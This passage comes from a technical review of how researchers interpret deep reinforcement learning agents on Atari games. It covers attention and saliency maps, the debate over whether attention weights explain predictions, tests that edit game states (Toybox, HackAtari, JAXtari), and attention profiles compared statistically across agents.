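Nikulin and colleagues then compared the maps with eye-tracking recordings of people playing the same games. One of their measures, shuffled AUC, tests whether a map gives higher values to the points a person looked at in that frame than to points people looked at in other frames. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The measure gives no advantage to a map that always highlights the spot where players usually look. DAQN and RS-PPO are earlier attention designs that they retrained for comparison.

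| Game | DAQN | RS-PPO | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.758 | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.698 |
| Enduro | 0.527 | 0.552 | 0.530 | 0.579 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.604 | 0.629 | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| Seaquest | 0.502 | 0.629 | 0.453 | 0.693 |
| Space Invaders | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.419 |

Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all the models beat chance and that none is a clear winner. The second conclusion holds, but two values in this table are below the chance level of 0.5. The measures also give conflicting results. In Enduro, Sparse FLS was easily the best on normalised scanpath saliency, which averages a standardised map over the points people looked at, with 1.588 against 0.922 for RS-PPO, but it was barely above chance on shuffled AUC.

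Even a close match between attention maps and human gaze would be weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because people look at things for their own reasons and an agent can play well using different information.

Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, also modified a PPO network, placing self-attention between its first two convolutional layers. Their main variant beat ordinary PPO in five of ten games, with three training runs per game. The gain was large in Demon Attack (315,727 against 222,650) and negligible in Freeway and Krull. They made their images with a version of Grad-CAM rather than by plotting the attention weights. This method weights the activity of a late layer by the gradient of the chosen action's score. The images are therefore saliency maps of a network that contains attention, and should not be compared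 directly with Mott and colleagues' maps.

### Maps displaced from their objects

Each attention weight belongs to a position in the network's grid, and researchers must decide which pixels that position represents. Most stretch the grid to the size of the screen. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that this misplaces the weights when convolutional filters overlap.

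The first layer of the standard Atari network applies 8-pixel-wide filters at 20 positions across an 84-pixel screen. The leftmost filter is centred on pixel 4, but stretching the 20-cell grid to the width of the screen makes each cell 4.2 pixels wide and centres the leftmost one on 2.1. The map is therefore 1.9 pixels too far left at the left edge and 1.9 pixels too far right at the right edge. Because the filters overlap, one object falls within several of them and can appear more than once on the map.

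Their Interpretable Feature Extractor begins with non-overlapping filters, which turn an 84 by 84 pixel screen into a 14 by 14 grid where each position covers its own 6 by 6 pixel square. The network computes one set of softmax weights over this grid and multiplies the features by them. Ordinary layers with overlapping filters follow, because the network learned less well with non-overlapping filters alone.

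Pham and Cangelosi trained the design on 57 games with a variant of Rainbow, a value-based algorithm related to DQN. It scored about as well as a standard convolutional network with attention. They report that its maps marked objects accurately in every game. In Mott and colleagues' maps of Space Invaders, they found that the weight on the enemies was shifted up and to the left in one head and down and to the left in another. They judged the maps' accuracy mostly by eye and acknowledge that interpretability has no standard benchmark. The design makes it clearer which pixels a weight refers to, but not how much those pixels influence the move.

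### Weight and contribution

Consider two positions with weights 0.8 and 0.2. At full weight, the value at the first would add 0.1 to the score for moving left, and the value at the second would add 2.0. The actual contributions are

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40

The map shows the first position four times as bright as the second, but the second contributes five times as much as the first. Mott and colleagues' check with small weights would not detect this mismatch, because the second position's weight of 0.2 is a quarter of the largest weight and would be above the cut-off.

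This comparison holds the attention weights fixed. If a researcher deletes the first position and the softmax gives all the weight to the second, the action score rises from 0.48 to 2.0. Deleting the second position instead lowers the score to 0.1. The first position adds little to the score directly, but its presence reduces the weight on the second. Any claim about influence therefore has to specify what is changed and whether the weights may adjust.

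In trained language models, values differ greatly in size. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2 some positions with low weights have much larger values than others. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted value, ‖αᵢvᵢ‖, instead of αᵢ. This accounts for size, but a long value can still have no effect if the next layer doesn't use the features it encodes. For a game-playing agent, a researcher could also calculate how much each weighted value adds to an action score, but only if there are no nonlinear layers in between, and Mott and colleagues' agent has several.

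### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights concerns language processing. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks use a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, followed by an attention layer. The paper's argument has two explicit premises.

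The first premise is that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared each word's weight with its gradient and with the change in output from deleting the word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. For film reviews, the average correlation between weights and gradients was only about 0.37. Gradients and word deletion generally agreed better with each other than with the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found these experiments convincing. Jain and Wallace caution that gradients and deletion are not ground truth, so a low correlation does not show which measure is wrong.

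The second premise is that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the network put most weight on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, usually from a few telling words in the medical notes.

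Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained network had produced the substitute weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, but Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights alone. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 numbers per review to preserve a single output. To make a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative networks to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. The networks did so with about the same accuracy as the original, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested was possible.

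They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.503 with the alternative ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered, but on the anaemia task both sets worked equally well.

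Jain and Wallace's conclusion also assumes that a second set of weights that gives the same prediction discredits the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights can provide one explanation among several. This is a good defence if an explanation only has to be plausible to a person. They conceded that it is weaker if the explanation has to be faithful, and that their own alternative networks should make researchers cautious about treating weights as the only true explanation.

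Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are especially useful for comparing agents. The first trains the same design from different random starting weights. If two PPO agents trained this way differ in their attention maps as much as a PPO agent and an A2C agent do, the difference between algorithms means little. The second replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the network. On two news tasks, the language networks did almost as well with equal weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter discarded those tasks as useless for the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

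Nikulin and colleagues' results include a comparison close to the second test. If their module gives every position the same weight, it only rescales the features, so the network is effectively the standard one. In Breakout and BeamRider, the standard network scored about as well as the network with the module. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, this makes the module's maps weaker evidence about how agents play these two games.

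*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of driving agents, acknowledges the ongoing dispute and interprets the weights more modestly, as the way a network allocates a limited resource among the parts of a scene. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) treats the weights as a first indication of importance, unreliable on its own. Kadem and Zheng argue that researchers should use maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by removing attention heads.

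### Mixing across layers and over time

Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were poor because recurrent networks mix information across words. The features at one word's position can contain information from every other word, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. When they used an encoder that processed each word separately, the average correlation for film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65.

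The same problem arises when a network has several attention layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Transformers add each layer's input to its output, so rollout averages the weight matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part that each position keeps, and then multiplies the layers together:

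Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

R = Â₂Â₁

Suppose that in the first layer the brick position puts 0.8 of its weight on the ball and 0.2 on itself, while the ball position puts all its weight on itself. After averaging, the brick position holds 0.4 ball and 0.6 brick. In the second layer it puts 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the ball, which become 0.95 and 0.05. Rollout gives the ball

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43

A map of the second layer alone would give it 0.1. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched gradients and the effects of removing input words more closely than raw attention weights did. Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so it accounts for how layers mix information across tokens but not for how much each token contributes to the output.

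Attention weights can also stay nearly the same when other parts of a network change. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that modifies the hidden activity of a robot controller while it runs. The attention maps from three late layers looked much the same with and without the modification, and the share of attention weight on the task's objects stayed close to its original level.

Mott and colleagues' agent has only one attention layer, but a recurrent visual layer before it combines each position with its immediate neighbours at every step. After ten steps, a position can hold information from ten cells away, so attention to that position may not show where the information came from. Tang and colleagues' agents avoid some of this ambiguity because they pick a few image patches and discard the rest.

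Memory can also delay a weight's effect. Mott and colleagues' agent could attend to the ball at one step, store its path in the core, and move the paddle several steps later, when the weight on the ball was close to zero. The map at that later step would then omit the information that determined the move, much as blurring only the latest frame can miss what an agent remembers. A network without memory can have a milder version of this problem if it receives several frames at once. In one of Manchin and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man sequences, the map highlights an empty spot in the latest frame where an enemy had been visible in an earlier one.

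## Testing explanations by changing the game

Researchers usually interpret a saliency map by watching it alongside the agent's play. Greydanus and colleagues saw saliency stay on one spot in the Breakout wall until the agent had opened a tunnel, a gap that lets the ball reach the space above the bricks and clear many of them quickly. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". Descriptions like this combine several claims, and a map does not support them all equally well.

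### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example from Breakout | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A region changes an output in one state | Blurring the gap in this frame changes the action scores | Alter that region and rerun the network |
| An object matters across states | Gaps in the wall affect the action scores throughout play | Repeat the change in many frames, with gaps in different places |
| The agent represents a concept | The network responds to tunnels as such, wherever they are | Change the scene but keep the tunnel, and see whether the response stays the same |
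| The representation produces a behaviour | The agent aims at the tunnel because it has detected one | Add, move or remove a tunnel and record where the ball goes |

A perturbation map tests the claim about a region directly. Averaging maps over many frames can support the claim about an object. Neither method shows that the agent has a concept of a tunnel. The tunnel's pixels are also a dark patch, a break in a row of edges and a place the ball often goes, and the network might respond to any of these. Researchers can test the claims about concepts and behaviour by changing the game or by intervening on activity inside the network, but changing the game is often simpler.

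### How often researchers test their explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning. They examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 interpreted salient areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87 per cent) also included an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with an experiment to test it.

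Two of these experiments come from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route from its training. The agent kept to the old route and left the pellet. Their Space Invaders agent habitually shot from the left. When they inverted the triangle of enemy ships, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. The third comes from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), whose images suggested that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. When they ran several games, the agent mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

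The survey's percentages depend heavily on one paper, since 17 of the 46 claims come from Yang and colleagues (2018). The result is similar when counting papers instead, because only two of the 11 tested any of their listed claims. The survey does not cover every experiment in those papers. It omits Mott and colleagues' test with the pasted fish because none of the listed claims concerns it.

Some claims would be difficult to test. One paper describes a diver in Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy" because the agent shot at it, but Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. They also warn that people understand games in terms of objects and goals, and so tend to assume that a network does too.

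### Changing pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to show what saliency methods leave out. In simplified form, it is:

game state → pixels → action scores → action → next game state

The game draws each picture from its state, which includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. The network turns the picture's pixels into action scores, and many rounds of these two steps make up the agent's behaviour. Saliency methods change the pixels without changing the game state. Blurring the ball, for instance, produces a picture the game would never draw, so researchers may learn little about normal play from the network's response. If they instead move the ball in the game state, the game draws the new picture as usual.

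Atrey and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention:

| Type | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that a person would not notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

In causality research, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes something else that matters. An intervention's type depends on the concept under study. For example, mirroring the wall preserves the concept of a tunnel, but not the concept of a tunnel on the left. Mott and colleagues' fish changed the picture and what a viewer would see in it, but not the game state, so it fits none of the scheme's three types.

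Editing the game state is difficult on the standard Atari platform, which runs the original closed programs. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, which recreates Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a Toybox game, export its state, edit it and resume play. The games are not exact copies, so Tosch, Clary and colleagues (*Toybox*, 2019) used three algorithms to train 30 agents per game on both platforms. The agents' scores and rankings were broadly similar across platforms for Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox includes only the first level.

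Atrey and colleagues suggest making explanations testable by writing them in a standard form: a set of objects X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. For Breakout, one such explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which makes it move the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. They tested this and two other explanations on A2C agents with the standard Atari network, using gradient, blur and object-removal saliency maps.

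### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues started with a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. They mirrored the wall, with and without the ball and paddle, and shifted it sideways by various distances. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern was still not preserved. They concluded that the saliency depended on location and could not be explained by the tunnel's presence alone.

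This is good evidence against the idea that the agent responds to tunnels in general, but Atrey and colleagues measured only the maps in this experiment, not where the agent aimed after the change.

Tosch and colleagues directly tested whether a PPO agent aims at tunnels. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit the remaining brick quickly in any column. This agent quickly cleared one column near the centre, took longer over the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left, and took about equally long over the rest. It sent the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

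An agent that keeps hitting the same place will eventually make a tunnel there, even if it has no concept of a tunnel. Nikulin and colleagues had speculated similarly about one of their agents, which seemed to aim wherever it had already broken through.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves through a maze and scores points for covering each section of track while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. They tested this by changing the displayed number in four ways:

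- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it by 1 to 20 at every step

Reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but saliency on the score barely changed from its original pattern. Atrey and colleagues found correlations of between 0.041 and 0.274 between changes in reward and changes in object-removal saliency over the first 1,000 steps. Even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

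The paper's text describes only one of these correlations as statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance, but its appendix shows that three of the four are. The discrepancy matters little, because neighbouring steps in a game are not independent observations. When an agent died, Atrey and colleagues set its saliency to zero and kept its reward at the last value, so an early death affected both measures and built some correlation into the calculation.

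They conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, and the result supports this, since no one could have predicted from the maps which change would do the most harm. But changing the digits made the agent play worse, so the digits do influence its policy, as their high saliency suggested. Saliency estimates how strongly the output depends on a region, not whether that dependence is useful. In this experiment, saliency stayed steady while reward fell, which is what one would expect if the agent kept using a score that had become misleading, as a driver might keep relying on a broken speedometer.

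It is less certain whether the agent used the score to keep its place on a route, because unfamiliar digits might disrupt the network in some other way. Similar changes to another part of the screen that should not matter would have provided a useful comparison.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured saliency again. The table gives the range of correlations across the five enemies. Negative values mean that closer enemies were more salient.

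| Saliency method | Ordinary play | After moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object removal | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

The object-removal range leaves out one published value, −0.298, which is probably a misprint for −0.030. The paper reports the published value as not significant, but a correlation that large over 1,000 frames would have to be significant.

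Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience for any of the three methods. Their appendix contradicts this for the blur maps, where each of the five enemies was slightly but significantly more salient when it was closer in ordinary play. After the enemies were moved to new positions, only one still showed a significant relationship, and it was weak. The pattern people see in such maps can therefore be real even if distance doesn't cause it. This is a stronger argument for intervening than the paper's, which treats the pattern mainly as the observer's mistake.

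Tosch and colleagues' work suggests a possible source of the pattern. Amidar's enemies appear to follow fixed loops, so an enemy's distance from the player is correlated with its position on the screen and the time in the game. The network could be responding to position or time instead of distance.

Tosch and colleagues also tested whether an A2C agent had learned to avoid enemies by changing how the enemies moved. When the enemies started close to the player, the agent at first did surprisingly well, because it used the jump button to get past them. With jumping disabled, it died quickly under every movement rule except the fixed loops from its training. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. There is little reason to expect such an agent to respond more strongly to nearby enemies.

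### When saliency does not follow an object

If saliency does not follow a tunnel when it is moved, the map may be unfaithful, or the agent may never have learned a concept of a tunnel that applies everywhere. Atrey and colleagues' method assumes that a learned policy should respond in the same way to scenes that mean the same thing to a person, but there is good evidence that many policies do not.

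Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an improved version of DQN in Amidar. In one example, they marked a single section of track as already covered before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the original. After changes like this, or after starting in a new place, the agent often stood still. The changed states on which the agent did worst also produced activity in the network's last layer unlike anything from training, which suggests that what the network had learned about ordinary states did not carry over.

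The standard Atari network does not automatically respond to an object the same way in every position. Shifting an object by eight pixels moves its features by one position on the last convolutional grid, and the 512-unit layer has separate weights for each position. The network can therefore learn to respond to a tunnel on the left without learning to respond to one on the right, especially if the agent nearly always digs on the left.

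To interpret the map, a researcher also needs to know what the agent does:

| | Agent aims at the moved tunnel | Agent aims at the old place |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency moves with the tunnel | Supports the tunnel explanation | The tunnel affects the output but does not guide the aim |
| Saliency does not move with the tunnel | The map probably misses something the policy uses | The agent probably has no general concept of a tunnel, and the map may be faithful |

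Atrey and colleagues' Breakout experiment shows only that the saliency did not move with the tunnel. Tosch and colleagues' result makes it more likely that the agent lacked the concept, although they tested a different agent trained with a different algorithm. The Amidar results support the same conclusion. These experiments are strong evidence against the explanations people had drawn from the saliency maps, but weak evidence that the maps themselves were wrong.

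A sensible-looking map can also lead to a mistaken explanation. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained PPO agents on Pong, where the computer opponent constantly follows the ball. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. But when the researchers hid the opponent without changing its play, the agent could no longer catch the ball. It had learned to place its paddle using the opponent's position instead of the ball's. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but viewers could easily have assumed that the agent was watching its opponent rather than using it to locate the ball.

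### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis but need other evidence to support it. This conclusion is convincing for claims about concepts and the behaviour they produce, but too sweeping for the claim that a region of the picture affects an output in one state. A perturbation map measures that effect directly, though only for an artificial change to the picture.

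Atrey and colleagues also tested only three saliency methods, on A2C agents without memory playing two games. They did not test LRP or attention layers. They expect repeated interventions to work poorly on agents with memory, because these agents can carry information from one altered state into the next.

A falsifiable explanation must predict the result of a particular change. "The agent understands tunnels" makes no such prediction. A better explanation would say that if one brick is left in any column, the agent will hit that brick sooner than it would with the column intact. A researcher can test this column by column, and a single column where it clearly fails would disprove the general claim.

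Some tests do not need a map. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) studied two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. During agent A's training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's side. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and pill side. When the floor matched the pill's side as it had in agent A's training, both agents went to the correct side at least 98 per cent of the time.

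The researchers then varied the pill's side independently of the floor. Agent B still found the pill with a probability of 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536 for pills on the left and 0.473 for pills on the right. The difference between observing and intervening appears in the formula for the second case:

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(goes left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

"Do" means that the researcher sets the pill's side, and the sum covers both floors. Suppose an agent always chooses its direction by the floor. With the pill on the left, it goes left on one floor and right on the other, so if the floors are equally common, the probability that it goes left is 0.5. In ordinary trials, a pill on the left always comes with the floor that sends the agent left, so the probability is 1.

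Moving the pill shows that agent A is not following it, but does not show what the agent follows instead. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the real cause can be much harder. An exploratory saliency map could help by suggesting what to change next, such as the floor if the map highlighted it. Beylier and colleagues added their behavioural tests partly in response to Atrey and colleagues' criticism.

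### Newer tools for editing games

Toybox covers only three games. *HackAtari* (2024) covers many more, with more than 224 variations of 33 games by 2025. It edits the memory of the original programs while they run. In one game, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pong variant made this way. Whenever the ball moves towards the agent, the software keeps the opponent still by resetting its vertical position to the previous value.

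Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that should make a game easier. Difficulty could explain why an agent does worse on a harder version, but it is a less plausible explanation on an easier one. They checked their choices with human players, whose scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Their Pong example shows why a map alone is not enough to demonstrate that an agent relies on a shortcut. They also argue that only altering the environment can demonstrate this, which is too strong, because changing the network can provide evidence as well.

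Editing memory can only change what the game stores there. In Kangaroo, a platform game, the positions of the ladders are not in memory, so HackAtari cannot move them. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games with editable source code. Researchers can change the rules, pictures or rewards before a game starts, or alter its state after any step. The games behave much like the originals but are not identical. Small differences between simulators can disrupt a trained agent's play, so researchers would normally have to train new agents in JAXtari instead of testing existing ones.

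Making games easier to edit also makes it easier to run uninformative tests. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes scores hard to compare. For example, if a researcher turns a bonus object into a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting it, as its training rewarded, will score lower even if it identifies the object perfectly.

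## Turning attention into a measurement that compares agents

Researchers can test an explanation of how one agent plays by editing the game. To compare dozens of agents, they also need a quick way to find the differences worth testing, and looking through each agent's heatmaps is a poor way to do this.

### Why heatmaps are hard to compare by eye

Plotting software often scales each saliency map to its own brightest pixel. Two agents' maps can then look the same even if the ball, the brightest object in both, scores 0.5 in one and 0.05 in the other. People notice a few bright pixels on the ball more easily than a faint tint over the whole wall, even when the tint adds up to more saliency. Agents that play differently also reach different screens, which may be why their maps differ.

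In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf pointed out that earlier studies of how maps change during training relied on people inspecting fewer than a dozen samples. They proposed calculating one number per object instead. Beylier and colleagues developed this into the attention profile in a later paper, first posted in November 2025 and published in revised form in 2026.

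### How the attention profile works

An attention profile lists the average saliency that each object or input channel receives over many observations. For the Atari agents, the calculation applies LRP twice to each frame.

The first pass starts at the network's output and hands relevance back one layer, to the 512 units of the fully connected layer. The researcher keeps the smallest set of units that together hold 90 per cent of this relevance, which reduces noise and saves computation. The second pass starts at one of these units, with a relevance of 1, and continues down to the pixels. Repeating it for every unit in the set gives one map per unit. The score for object o is then

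h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · rₖ(o, x)

Here N is the number of frames, x is a frame and k is one of the selected units. Rₖ(x) is the unit's relevance to the output, and rₖ(o, x) is the relevance in the unit's map, summed over the pixels of object o.

Suppose two units hold 6 and 3 of a total relevance of 10, so that together they reach the 90 per cent mark. Their maps divide up as follows:

| Unit | Relevance to output | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Elsewhere |
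|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The ball scores 6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.7, the paddle 1.5 and the bricks 2.1. These are 43, 24 and 33 per cent of the total for the three objects.

Beylier and colleagues chose the 512-unit layer because all four algorithms have it and it comes just before the output. However, the weights Rₖ still depend on outputs that mean different things in different algorithms.

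They also tested how much the profile depends on its two settings by varying the cut-off from 10 to 100 per cent and the number of frames from 5 to 200, using 3,072 combinations. The number of frames changed the exact values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few frames. They chose 50 frames to limit computing time.

### Five safeguards against untested stories

To answer criticism like Atrey and colleagues', Beylier and colleagues combined the profile with several checks:

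| Safeguard | What they did | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quantification | Calculated one number per object over 50 frames | Relying on a few striking pictures |
| Controlled comparison | Changed the algorithm or the rewards and kept the network design the same | Crediting a difference to the wrong cause |
| Behavioural tests | Recoloured objects, or made agents choose between two balls | Assuming that saliency affects play |
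| Tracking over training | Recalculated the profile many times as agents learned | Mistaking a feature of the untrained network for something learned |
| Replication | Repeated the main results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring | Relying on a quirk of LRP |

Only the behavioural tests fully answer the criticism from Atrey and colleagues. The other safeguards make the measurement more reliable, but people can still misinterpret it. One behavioural test, recolouring the bricks, shows whether an agent's play depends on their appearance. A profile can reasonably suggest that it does, which is a narrower claim than "the agent aims at tunnels".

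The controlled comparisons also do not fully isolate the effect of reward. Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and describe them as having distinct rewards but similar visuals. In the two versions with a second ball, however, that ball differs in both reward and movement. It bounces off the opponent's paddle in one version and passes through it in the other. A difference in attention between agents trained on these two versions could therefore come from the reward or the movement.

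The direction of differences replicated better than their size. In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share of saliency in PPO and A2C agents than the other three methods did. In the custom Pong games, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring gave the displayed score more saliency than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that in less sharp maps, saliency may spill from the paddle onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. Researchers should therefore compare profiles only when they come from the same saliency method.

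The profile also leaves out the background. In the custom Pong games, the three alternative methods assigned more than 60 per cent of their saliency to the background, so their profiles cover less than 40 per cent of the total. LRP assigned a much larger share to the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for choosing LRP, but it does not make LRP's maps more faithful.

### Large objects and small objects

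Because the profile adds up relevance over pixels, a large object can get a high score from many weak pixels. Suppose the bricks cover 600 pixels with a relevance of 0.001 each, and the ball covers 4 pixels with 0.05 each:

| Object | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 600 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Ball | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The bricks' total relevance is three times the ball's, but the ball's relevance per pixel is fifty times the bricks'. If these were the only objects, the bricks would get 75 per cent of the agent's attention, measured by total relevance.

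The 2024 metric used an average instead of a sum, dividing an object's relevance by the number of its pixels with non-zero relevance. In this example, the ball would score far higher than the bricks. But the average ignores how many pixels have relevance. If 6 of the 600 brick pixels had a relevance of 0.1 each and the rest had none, the bricks would score 0.1, the same as if all 600 had a relevance of 0.1. The sum is better for measuring how much of the total relevance falls on an object, and the average is better for measuring how concentrated it is.

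Beylier and colleagues tested the effect of size by training A2C agents on altered versions of Pong. When they doubled the size of the ball, its share of attention was much higher at the start of training, before the agents had learned anything, so the increase cannot reflect a learned strategy. Attention to the paddles then fell during training, whereas it rose slightly with a normal ball. Beylier and colleagues interpret this fall as a shift towards tracking the ball, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate such shifts from the effect of size on LRP.

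Changing the ball's speed gives a cleaner comparison because the objects look the same. When the ball moved faster but the paddles did not, agents attended more to their own paddle, until they attended to it more than to the opponent's. This is probably because a faster ball leaves less time to intercept it, which makes the task harder. These results are averages over three agents per setting.

The size problem is less serious when comparing agents than when comparing objects. If two agents see the same frames, the ball has the same number of pixels for both, so its size alone cannot explain why one agent gives it more attention. But if an agent's profile scores the bricks above the ball, that is weak evidence that the bricks matter more to that agent. Comparing this profile with the same network's profile before training would help show how much of the gap between the bricks and the ball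 comes from learning.

### Shares that must add up to one

The shares in a profile always add up to one, so when one object's share rises, at least one other share must fall. Consider two agents with these invented raw scores:

| Agent | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Ball's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20% |

The ball's raw score is the same for both agents, but its share is half as large for the second. Someone who looked only at the shares might conclude that the second agent had learned to ignore the ball. Ratios avoid this mistake because the ball scores twice as much as the paddle in both agents, regardless of the bricks' scores.

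Comparing agents' raw scores does not always work, because the total LRP score depends on the size of the network's output. An agent that predicts large future rewards would have high raw scores for every object.

Shares are also hard to compare between games when one has an object that the other lacks. A second ball takes up some of the total, so the other objects' shares fall even if the agent uses them as before. Beylier and colleagues therefore limited their statistical test on the custom Pong games to the two versions that contain both balls.

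### Testing whether groups of agents differ

Even agents trained with the same algorithm differ because their starting weights are random. To test whether agents trained with different algorithms differ more than this, Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities (ANOSIM), a statistical method that ecologists use to compare the species found at different sites.

The method starts with the distance between each pair of profiles. Beylier and colleagues used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For profiles of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), it is √(0.09 + 0 + 0.09), or about 0.42. ANOSIM then ranks all the distances from smallest to largest and calculates

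R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

Here r_B is the average rank for pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank for pairs from the same group, and N is now the number of agents. An R of 0 means the grouping is no better than random, and an R of 1 means every pair from different groups is farther apart than every pair from the same group.

Suppose two A2C agents have profiles 0.05 apart, two DQN agents have profiles 0.10 apart, and the four mixed pairs are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.50 apart. The same-group pairs have ranks 1 and 2, which average 1.5, and the mixed pairs have ranks 3 to 6, which average 4.5. R is therefore (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1.

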